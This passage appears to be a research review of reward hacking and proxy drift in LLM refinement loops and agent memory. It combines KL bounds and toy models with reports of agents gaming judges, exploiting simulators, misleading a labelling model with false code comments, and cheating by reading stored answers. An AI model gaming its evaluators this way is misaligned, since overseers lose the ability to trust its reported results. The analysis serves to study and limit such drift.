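Without training, feedback gave no consistent advantage. Evolutionary search found 8 points more than one-shot sampling in the synthetic settings, but slightly less in the other two groups. Iterative prompting did worse than one-shot sampling in two of the three groups. Liu and colleagues explain that a model with fixed weights stays close to the plans it would have written without feedback. On social media, iterative prompting reached a top score of 720, about a twenty-fifth of the top score with training.

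The evolutionary plans were also less realistic. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model judge rated their feasibility in the historical settings at 1.91, compared with 2.78 for iterative prompting and 2.80 for training. It rated their potential harm at 2.95, compared with about 1.93 for the other two. Liu and colleagues suspect that the severity came from invented institutional details. If so, the search may partly have been exploiting the simulator, which gave points for plans that a real institution would have stopped. The paper doesn't report these ratings for one-shot plans or for each round, so we can't tell whether the plans became less realistic as the search went on.

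### Ratings stored in memory

Customer service agents and personal assistants often have a memory that outlasts a conversation. The software saves what the agent did and how the user responded, then puts relevant records into the context when a similar request arrives. The weights stay the same, but records from one user can affect how the agent treats the next. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking that results from this, in which an agent reuses shortcuts that coincided with high ratings.

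Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the action that had worked before was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the histories, none of the models chose it in any of the cases. The researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so these rates measure how readily a model follows such a history, but not how often an agent would build one up in use.

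In a longer simulation with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, the agent's memory built up over 100 customer service interactions. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed about equally safe until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. They conclude that it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

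The rating may have accurately recorded one customer's satisfaction, but it left out the refund's cost to the company. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but Shao and colleagues report only one such run. They could have checked it directly by deleting the record of that refund and repeating the test at round 60. If one rating can have this effect, a gradual curve would be a poor model of this kind of drift, and a test after 50 rounds would have missed it.

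Records of past successes may also weaken a model's refusals, even without user ratings. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B save strategies from three rounds of software repair. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent without them. The extra text alone could explain part of this drop, since the experiment did not test an unrelated memory of similar length.

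In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of ratings from that of memory. They gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then a related request in each of three rounds, and saved every response. In one condition, a simulated user also criticised cautious answers and praised risky shortcuts. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across all models and both task types (answering questions and using tools). These averages come from the published results for each model, because three of the six averages in the paper's text don't match those results.

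| Round | Without feedback | With biased feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 75.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 8.0 |

The last column is the best estimate of the feedback's effect. In round 1 no feedback has arrived, and the two conditions are about equal, as expected. The rise within each column is harder to interpret because every round used different requests. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 78.3 to 89.2 per cent even with no memory, so the later requests were probably harder.

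The effect of feedback varied widely between models. In round 3 of the question-answering tasks, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate from 55 to 80 per cent and GPT-5's from 59 to 78, but GPT-4o's only from 91.7 to 94.0, because that rate had little room to rise. The simulated user was designed to prefer risky answers, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary users' ratings would raise the unsafe rate. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the effect levels off.

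An agent's memory can cause trouble even when its entries are true and its ratings are unbiased. *The Memory Trap* (2026) points out that an agent can generalise too far from an accurate record. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), truthful stored memories raised the rate of sycophantic failures from 19.3 per cent to between about 37.5 and 44.9 per cent, depending on the setting. Agents treated a user's stored opinion as a reason to agree with that user. This is a likely starting point for a loop in which users reward agreement, though the figures compare agents with and without memory and don't follow ratings over time.

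### Agents that post repeatedly

Several studies follow language models on social platforms, but they don't isolate the effect of popularity. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a platform like X where every user is a language model with a memory. The agents influenced one another, and 31 per cent shared at least one toxic post. That figure isn't evidence that likes made them more toxic, because it includes agents that posted something toxic only once, and some agents may have had hostile personalities in their initial prompts.

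*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) suggests one way toxicity could persist from round to round. Models imitating social media users produced toxic replies when the prompt included examples of those users' toxic comments. If a loop puts an account's most popular posts in the prompt, and some of them are toxic, the model may copy the tone without inferring why the posts were popular. Another simulation, *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), was too short to show whether its trends would level off or continue.

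Very little of this evidence involves real audiences. In the experiments described here, El and Zou's 38 survey participants were the only people whose reactions measured success, and they judged finished descriptions that no model went on to revise. El and Zou's simulated readers saw only the competing messages, so an invented death toll carried little risk. A real audience might limit the drift because, as El and Zou note, people can use outside knowledge to punish a fabricated claim, though most people scrolling through a feed don't check the source article either.

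A direct test would compare two versions of the same agent over many posts. One version would receive the real number of likes for each of its earlier posts, and the other would receive the same numbers in shuffled order. Independent raters would check both sets of posts for false claims and abuse. If only the version with the real numbers became more harmful, the audience's reactions would be the likely cause. Running this test on a public platform would expose readers to whatever the agent learned to write. That is a good reason to start with paid volunteers who know what they are reading.

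## How the gap grows with the number of rounds

Some of the loops described so far ran for three rounds and others for more than a thousand, so it would help to know how the proxy gap grows with the number of rounds. Most of the theory concerns a single round of selection. Extending it to many rounds takes only one more step, but the result bounds the drift from only one of its causes.

### One round of selection

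In best-of-n, a model writes *n* outputs for the same request, each without seeing the others. An evaluator scores them, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* means a more extensive search.

KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the model from its usual behaviour. If *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes output *y* in a single attempt, and *P*(*y*) is the probability that selection ends with *y*, then

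KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 when selection changes nothing. If selection limited the model to half of its usual outputs and left their relative frequencies alone, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. Limiting it to one output in a hundred would give 4.6 nats.

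For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This formula comes from ranking the outputs by score. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile *u* between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* drafts falls at *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Putting these two densities into the definition gives the formula exactly, provided the model almost never writes the same output twice. Many papers treated the formula as exact in general, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model answers yes or no with equal probability, selection can at most make it always give the higher-scoring answer, so the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats however large *n* is. The formula gives 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000.

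Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as *n* grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) stood in for the human. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used one of these as the proxy, and let it pick the best of *n* outputs from a GPT-3 model. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's average score followed the curve

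*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The size of the model that wrote the outputs made almost no difference to the gap.

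Quality declines slowly on this curve because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If quality peaked at a divergence of 3 nats (about 54 drafts), it would fall back to its starting level at 12 nats (about 440,000 drafts).

A more recent experiment measured quality by whether answers were correct, instead of using a model to stand in for a human. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and had dropped to 71.5 per cent by *n* = 512. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. By the formula, 512 drafts allow a divergence of at most 5.2 nats, so a moderate divergence can remove nearly all of a model's accuracy.

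Quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four regimes by how average quality changes with the proxy score at each end of the score range.

| Regime | Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Quality rises with the score | Quality rises with the score |
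| Rise, then fall | Quality rises with the score | Quality falls as the score rises |
| Decline, then recovery | Quality falls as the score rises | Quality rises with the score |
| Immediate decline | Quality falls as the score rises | Quality falls as the score rises |

A judge might correctly give bad essays low scores but give its highest scores to the most overwritten ones. The highest-scoring of 4 drafts lies on average at the 80th percentile of scores, where this judge may still be reliable, but the highest-scoring of 40 lies at about the 98th, where it may not be. The quality of the top-scoring draft would then rise over the first few drafts and fall as more are added.

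Khalaf and colleagues claim that, for any bounded measure of quality, the curve can turn at most once as *n* grows. That is too strong. Suppose average quality at score percentile *u* is *u* − *u*¹⁰ + 0.5*u*¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative. Best-of-n then gives an average quality of

*n*/(*n* + 1) − *n*/(*n* + 10) + 0.5*n*/(*n* + 100).

Quality rises to 0.53 at *n* = 3, falls to 0.31 at about *n* = 50, and recovers to 0.46 at *n* = 1,000. Going by the table, we would expect a steady gain, because quality rises with the score at both ends of the range. The claim holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which may be common. Still, someone who has seen quality rise, fall or recover over a few values of *n* can't be sure that it won't change direction again.

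### Selecting again in every round

Suppose a loop runs for *k* rounds. In each round, the generator writes *n* revisions of the current draft, and the loop keeps the one with the highest score. The natural comparison is the same loop without selection, where the generator writes one revision per round and the loop always accepts it.

At any round, both chains start from some history *h*, meaning the request, the drafts kept so far and any feedback on them. Given *h*, the selecting loop is simply running best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved their bound for every possible prompt, so it holds for every *h*. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence over the whole sequence of drafts is the sum of the average divergences at each round:

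KL(all *k* drafts) = Σₜ E[KL(draft *t*, given *h*)] ≤ *k*(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The final draft alone can't have diverged by more than the whole sequence, so the limit applies to it too.

A round of 4 drafts allows 0.64 nats, so ten rounds allow 6.4. Writing all 40 drafts in one round would allow only 2.7 nats, and a single round would need about 1,600 drafts to allow 6.4. In terms of the earlier example, 2.7 nats is like limiting the model to one in 15 of its usual outputs, and 6.4 nats to one in 580.

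More rounds can find more because each round builds on the partial successes of earlier ones. Suppose an exploit takes three separate edits, each with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in any one revision, and the judge gives credit for each edit. A generator working from the first draft makes all three only one time in a thousand, so 40 drafts in a single round find the exploit about 4 per cent of the time. If the 40 drafts are instead split into ten rounds of 4, the loop has a 34 per cent chance of finding the next edit in each round and keeps each edit it finds. It completes the exploit about 72 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a genuine improvement that takes three edits, which is why people use these loops.

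Revising over many rounds makes no difference for an exploit that takes only one edit, because 40 drafts give it 40 chances to appear with or without the rounds. Wahi makes the related point that a small divergence can be enough to concentrate a system's output on an exploit the model already produces fairly often. So a method with a smaller divergence isn't necessarily less likely to go wrong.

The closest published counterpart to this many-round limit concerns a single response written in blocks. In the method from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), a model writes several versions of the next block of a few words, keeps the one that scores best, and continues from there. It reaches rewards similar to those of ordinary best-of-n with far fewer versions. Beirami and colleagues extended their bound to this case. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language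 Models* (2025) gives limits of 2.9 nats for 2 versions per block, 9.4 for 4, 18.1 for 8 and 27.7 for 16. Each is about 15 times the limit for a single choice, which would fit a typical response of about 15 blocks. Going from 2 versions to 16 raised the limit almost tenfold, but the reward less than doubled.

### What the limit leaves out

This limit applies to the difference between a chain that selects drafts by score and one that doesn't. It doesn't count how far either chain moves from the first draft, which can be a long way even without selection. The essay loop did not select drafts by score, so *n* was 1 and the limit is zero. The judge's comments and the generator's own habits still moved the text, but both chains contain them equally.

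The limit also depends on the loop discarding the losing drafts. If the generator can read them in later rounds, it gets information from all *n* scores, and the comparison chain no longer describes what it would have written without selection. The limit does not cover a loop that can keep the old draft when no revision beats it, as in the translation study. A chain that always accepts the new revision would almost never repeat a draft exactly, so the loop's divergence from that chain could be enormous even if the loop had only kept the same draft.

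Gao and colleagues' curve does not necessarily apply to a loop of many rounds, because their values of α and β describe one round of selection. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. If the curve did apply, quality that peaked at 3 nats would have lost its whole gain by 12 nats, which a loop with 4 drafts per round could reach in 19 rounds.

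Gao and colleagues considered repeated rounds of training with a new reward model in each round. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, so splitting a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds would raise final quality by β*d* log *k*. This benefit would require people to collect fresh judgements between rounds. A refinement loop normally has no such step, so its later rounds push further into the same errors.

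### A toy model of score and quality

A divergence limit bounds how far selection can move a language model, but it doesn't show whether the work gets better. A toy model helps show that. Each revision randomly changes both the draft's quality and the judge's error about the draft. The two changes are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is quality plus error, and in each round the loop keeps the highest-scoring of 10 revisions.

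The change in score is the sum of the changes in quality and error, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 10 normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by an average of 2.18 points per round. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this rise. In each round, quality therefore improves by an average of 1.09 points, and the gap between score and quality grows by the same amount.

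Gao and colleagues give the general rule for independent normal errors, which is that the share of the gain that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This share is always positive, so they conclude that quality would never fall as the score rose if random error were a proxy's only flaw. Quality did fall in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to reward models failing on outputs unlike their training data.

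A noisy judge alone is therefore not enough to make quality decline. Suppose the average revision lowers quality by 1.3 points, as it might if the draft is already good and most edits make it worse. The score still rises by 0.88 points per round, while quality falls by 0.21. This happens for any average loss between 1.09 and 2.18 points, because selection then more than offsets the loss in the score but only partly offsets it in quality.

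The table shows the total changes after ten rounds. In the last row, the judge makes a new, unrelated error on every draft, and nothing in the text carries that error into the next draft.

| Version | Score | Quality | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors build up; average revision neutral | +21.8 | +10.9 | 10.9 |
| Errors build up; average revision loses 1.3 | +8.8 | −2.1 | 10.9 |
| New errors each round; average revision neutral | +12.0 | +10.9 | 1.1 |

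The gap grows by the same amount in the first two versions, although one user ends up with a much better draft and the other with a worse one. In the last version, the gap appears in the first round and then stops growing, because each new error replaces the old one. The gap therefore accumulates only if the judge's mistakes stay in the text.

Quality in the toy model rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Early in Gao and colleagues' curve, quality rises with the square root of the divergence, which would suggest a gain proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. The two differ because each round in the toy model starts from the latest draft. Even without selection, the possible drafts spread further apart with each round, so selection has a wider range to work on.

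In the model, quality can also rise and then fall. This happens if, for example, the average revision is neutral in the first round and its effect on quality falls by 0.2 points in each later round, because a better draft is harder to improve. Quality then peaks after round 6, at 3.5 points above its starting level, and by round 11 it is only 1.0 point above that level. Between rounds 6 and 11, the total gain in score grows from 10.1 to 12.9. Someone following the score would see progress slow, as it also does when a draft is really improving and is nearly finished.

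Quality can decline even if the average revision does no harm, when the changes the judge scores highest tend to damage the text. For example, if the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, the score rises by 2.48 per round and quality falls by 0.19. Choosing from more revisions (a larger *n*) makes the decline worse in this case, but it would help in the earlier example, where the average loss was 1.3. There, choosing from 20 revisions would give an expected gain of 1.32, just enough to cancel the loss.

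*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a deterministic example. The benchmark counts only the tasks an agent solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it would eventually solve. Over *k* updates, the benchmark score can rise every time, from 0 to *k*, while the true score falls every time, from 2*k* to *k*. This happens, for example, if each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. A rule that accepts an update only when the benchmark score improves would accept all of them. The gap between the two scores is zero at the end, even though the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start.

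### Why the curves flatten

Real scores usually level off, unlike the toy model's, which rises forever. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), most of the benefit of refining answers to mathematics problems came in the first round, and accuracy typically stopped improving by round 2 or 3. On a set of science questions, one model's accuracy rose from 53.3 per cent to 55.2 after one round, then slipped to 54.7 and 54.1, though differences that small could be chance. *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025) describes a loop that rewrites web content to give it more influence on the answers of AI search engines. The content's scores rose for about five of ten rounds, then levelled off or declined.

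Some curves flatten because the score reaches its maximum. A judge that has given an essay 10 out of 10 can't raise its score, and a program can't pass more than all of its visible tests. Quality can still fall. If every revision gets the top mark, the loop in effect picks among them at random. In the toy model with an average loss of 1.3, selection offset most of the damage before the ceiling, and quality fell by only 0.21 per round. At the ceiling, quality would fall by the full 1.3 per round while the score stayed flat.

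Honest gains also run out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model a loop in which a model reconsiders its own answer each round and sees only the latest version. Let *c* be the probability that it keeps a correct answer and *r* the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If *A*ₜ is accuracy after round *t*, then

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *cA*ₜ + *r*(1 − *A*ₜ).

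If *c* and *r* don't change from round to round, accuracy approaches a fixed level *L* = *r*/(1 − *c* + *r*), and the distance from it shrinks by a factor of *c* − *r* each time:

*A*ₜ = *L* − (*c* − *r*)ᵗ(*L* − *A*₀).

A model that keeps 95 per cent of its correct answers and repairs 20 per cent of its wrong ones has *L* = 80 per cent. If it starts at 60 per cent accuracy, it reaches 65 per cent after one round and about 75 per cent after five. Yang and colleagues estimated *c* and *r* from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds across eight models and eight sets of problems. The final level did not depend on the starting accuracy.

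The paper calls *L* an upper bound, but it is better described as the level at which accuracy settles. If the same model started at 90 per cent, perhaps because a stronger model had written the first answers, the formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 87.5 per cent after one round and about 82 after five, even though nothing had rewarded bad answers. The experiments repeated the question without a judge or score, so they explain why quality levels off but not what happens to a proxy. A judge's approval could follow the same kind of rule but settle at a higher level, in which case the gap between approval and accuracy would level off too.

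What the judge knows sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a judge that has learned from *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs. They prove that selection can raise true quality by at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality across outputs, *K* is the KL divergence, and *p* is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given request. While *K* is the smaller term, more search can bring a real gain. After that, the judge has no more information to offer, and further search can only follow its errors. To double this ceiling, the logarithm has to quadruple, for example by raising 2*pM* from about 100 to 100 million.

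The proof assumes that the quality of each output is an independent normal draw, which isn't true of successive drafts of one essay. Aouad and colleagues also tested the prediction by training judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew about as slowly as the formula implies. But for the smallest judge, growth with the logarithm fitted almost as well as growth with its square root (an R-squared of 0.990 against 0.992), so the results support slow growth more than the exact formula. A judge in a refinement loop usually works from a prompt and has no *M*, but its scores also carry limited information about a given draft.

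Revisions start to repeat themselves. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The versions soon alternated between two forms. One sentence alternately called the US Senate filibuster "a safeguard" and "a protection". They scored how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. The English scores for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Polishing a text gave 0.86 and translating it back and forth gave 0.87, so the pattern isn't limited to paraphrasing.

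Neither switching between four prompts nor switching between models from different companies broke the cycle. Part of the effect may come from the set-up, because at each step the researchers took ten candidates and continued with the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Their loop also had no judge to request specific improvements, and such a request gives a model more reason to write something new than a request for another paraphrase does.

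Repetition would slow the growth of both the score and the gap, because selection has less effect when the revisions are alike. If the spread of revisions in the toy model shrank by a fifth each round, the score could rise by at most 10.9 points in total, and quality by at most 5.4. Repetition would also bring the true divergence well below the many-round limit, which is close to the true value only when a model rarely writes the same thing twice.

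Ratings can also rise and then fall instead of reaching a plateau. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) reports ratings for every round of a system that refined advice for rice growers in Japan. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 at round 3, then fell to 2.64 at round 10. Language models' average rating rose from 4.78 to 6.21 at round 4, then fell to 5.18 at round 10. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.10 points for the first version to 2.54 for the last. Someone who compared only those two versions would conclude from the models' ratings that the advice had improved, even though the scientists rated the last version lower than the first.

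### Why the experiments give no common growth law

The studies of refinement loops plot different quantities against the number of rounds. Pan and colleagues plotted average scores from the judge and the readers, and Xu and colleagues plotted the average error of a model's self-ratings. The 100-step kernel study reported a share of runs. McKee-Reid and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of runs in which the model had used the checklist exploit.

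These measures can produce quite different curves for the same runs. In a hypothetical set of many runs, a draft without an exploit has a 5 per cent chance of gaining one in each round, and a draft with one has a 20 per cent chance of losing it. The exploit adds 10 points to the score and nothing to quality.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that have ever had the exploit | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
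| Runs that have it now | 5% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| Average gap | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Gap that one run in ten exceeds or equals | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The top row shows that almost every run eventually goes wrong. The average gap suggests a mild problem that stops growing after about ten rounds, and the bottom row suggests a sudden jump. All three descriptions are true, but converting one into another requires knowing how often runs drop the exploit.

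The horizontal axes don't match either. A round of essay revision produces one new draft, while a step in a tree search may extend any of dozens of programs, and a round of peer-review revision may include several candidates and several reviews. Converting everything to KL divergence wouldn't solve this, because the many-round limit omits any shift that feedback causes without selection.

A curve fitted to one loop is therefore a poor guide to another, and may be a poor guide to later rounds of the same loop. Yang and colleagues' formula is the most useful of those described here because researchers can estimate its two probabilities from a single round and check its prediction against the next few. To do the same for the proxy gap, they would need the judge's score and an independent measure of quality for every draft in every run, including discarded drafts. With the discarded drafts, they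 could estimate how much the average revision changes quality and how the judge's errors relate to quality, which determine whether the toy model's drafts improve or decline.

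## What limits the drift

An intervention against drift can reduce the evaluator's mistakes, remove a bad version before the loop reuses it, or stop the loop sooner. Most of the evidence comes from a single system or a few tasks, and researchers have tested two of the better-measured methods on only one round of selection.

### Better information for the evaluator

Xu and colleagues found that accurate feedback from outside the model significantly reduced self-bias and actually improved the outputs. An outside evaluator also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the generator.

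Inaccurate outside feedback can do lasting damage. Wahi describes a software fault that reversed some human reviewers' decisions about contracts, so that one agreement without mandatory tax clauses was labelled compliant. The checking model correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked its report as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the checker's prompt, which raised the checker's score but made it worse at checking contracts. In a one-off evaluation, the fault would have produced only one wrong mark, but because the optimiser changed the prompt in response, the missing rules would affect every later contract.

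A judge can also start each round with a fresh context, so that its earlier praise doesn't influence its scores. Its fixed preferences still do, and the translation and peer-review loops raised scores even with little or no history.

Hiding a model's claims about its work from the judge can sometimes limit the drift. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a system called ACES in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The goal was to cover every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments to simple code claiming that it involved unrelated skills such as tree traversal, and the labelling model copied the claims. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. This fix only works when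 the work can be separated from the claims about it. A peer reviewer, for example, can't judge a paper without reading the authors' description of what they did.

For programs, better information usually means more visible tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, as the held-out tests do, and in a further version made some of them about as hard as the held-out tests. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They argue that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but had no signal to do it. When the work is too hard for the agent, they argue, the extra tests impose conflicting requirements on code whose parts depend closely on one another.

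A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better program, though. Suppose a program passes 95 per cent of single-feature tests and 60 per cent of combined ones, a gap of 35 points. If half of the visible tests are now combined ones, the visible score falls to 77.5 per cent and the gap to 17.5 points, even though the program hasn't changed. The more accurate visible score is useful to the user, but only a higher held-out score would show that the agent had written better software.

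### Repairing the judge

If the judge is the weak part of the loop, the obvious fix is to adjust its prompt until its scores match human ratings. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Its scores were too high. For example, it gave a robustness score of 4 to a service that never released the memory it used, while a human expert gave the service a 1.

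Tuning seemed to work on a subset of 15 directories, where the judge gave exactly the same score as the people on 12 (80 per cent). With the same prompt, it matched the reference scores on only 28 of the 54 directories in the full set (51.9 per cent). If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent), so the result on the full set understates the drop.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate their scores had labelled the other 39. The judge may have matched the model's labels less often partly because they were worse. Having people score those 39 directories would settle this, at some expense.

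Rewriting the rubric didn't help on the full set. Wahi tried stricter definitions, instructions to verify each step, and rules that capped the score for particular defects, but agreement stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent. It reached 51.9 per cent only when Wahi left the rubric alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that gives the score first then produces reasons to justify it. The change takes almost no effort and is probably worth making, but the evidence is slight. The judge matched 28 directories instead of the original 25, in a single run with models from one family.

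Automatic repair can also break the judge. In an early prototype, a model rewrote the judge's prompt, and software kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, so the software filled in a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The software selected the broken prompt, and only a human check caught it. A loop that repairs a judge needs its own evaluator, whose scores can be misleading in the same way.

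### Models that review their own runs

Another option, called retrospection, is to have the model look back over its own run for exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the study of GPU kernels and algorithm problems, tested this in four set-ups. Without retrospection, an average of 78.5 per cent of kernel runs across three models improved the proxy score without a real gain. Two of the set-ups lowered this rate to 61.5 and 59.1 per cent, and the other two did not reduce it. On the algorithm problems, one set-up raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

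The fall on kernels looks too large to be noise, but the rise on algorithm problems could be noise. Combining the published margins for the three models gives rates without retrospection of 78.5 ± 1.7 for kernels and 44.1 ± 8.0 for algorithm problems. If the rates with retrospection vary about as much, the margin for a difference between two rates is 2.5 points for kernels and 11.3 for algorithm problems. The falls of 17 and 19 points on kernels are about seven and eight times their margin, while the rise of 20.7 points on algorithm problems is less than twice its margin. If these margins are standard errors, chance alone would produce a change that large relative to its margin in at least one of four set-ups about a quarter of the time.

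Even the kernel result needs some caution, because the benefit might be different on other kernels. With only 43 kernels, a margin of error as small as 1.7 points can't account for which ones the researchers chose. It probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same kernels.

Quoting only the two successful set-ups also makes retrospection look more effective than it was overall. The study's overall rates, 73.8 per cent for kernels and 46.8 for algorithm problems, cover the set-up without retrospection and the four with it. If all five count equally, the average rate with retrospection was 72.6 per cent on kernels and 47.5 on algorithm problems. That is about 6 points lower on kernels and 3 points higher on algorithm problems than without it. Someone who adopted retrospection without knowing which version suited their task should expect results closer to these averages.

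A model reviewing its own run has the same blind spots it had when it wrote the code. Looking for exploits could also give it ideas for new ones. This might explain a rise in exploits, but with only ten algorithm problems, any rise may be due to chance.

In *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), the model repairs the rubric as well as the answer. If this works, it closes a loophole for every later draft, which correcting a single answer does not do. But the rubric may be the model's only evidence of what the user wants. A rule that rewards essays for exceeding 900 words could be a careless proxy for depth or a real requirement of a scholarship committee. A model that will be scored against the repaired rubric could also make it easier to satisfy. The placeholder in Wahi's prototype is an extreme example of raising a score by removing the standard. The person who wrote the rubric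 should therefore see the repair before the loop uses it.

### Separate checks on each version

A second agent can check the programs before the search builds on them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The second agent read each program and removed suspected exploits from the pool that later programs could build on. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6 per cent when the writing agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

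Without the checker, exploits pushed the highest recorded scores above 10 billion, even though the sum of the circles' radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles can't cover more than the area of the square.

The published scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the checker improved GPT-5.2-Codex's results. For the runs without a checker, the researchers discarded scores above 3 afterwards and reported the best remaining score.

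| GPT-5.2-Codex | Best valid score with checker | Best valid score without checker |
|---|---|---|
| No database | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| With database | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |

Even with absurd scores in its pool, the search found a legitimate program at least as good as the one from the cleaned pool. The checker also used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. Two runs per version on one task are too few to show that the checker is useless, though. All four scores are close to AlphaEvolve's best result, about 2.636, which left little room for improvement.

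A rule that rejects any score above 2.88 would catch exploits this crude with almost no computation. A checking agent is more useful against exploits with believable scores, but the study doesn't report how many of those it caught or how many honest programs it removed by mistake.

In Wahi's prompt-writing system, a model grades changes to the prompt, but it can't overrule a fixed rule that rejects one. The rules check, for instance, that a change doesn't tell the agent to read files and that the edited prompt still works with the rest of the software. Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the rules and the grader had accepted a change that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The grader had read the new text, but the drop could be seen only by running the prompt. Two other rejections don't seem to have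 involved exploits, because the optimiser had followed its instructions, which allowed more added examples than the rule did.

Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score signals cheating. The idea came from a faulty case that treated the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal contract violation. Agents that had found stored answers passed all 47 cases, including this one, but the pass rate was 68.1 per cent once they had no access to the files.

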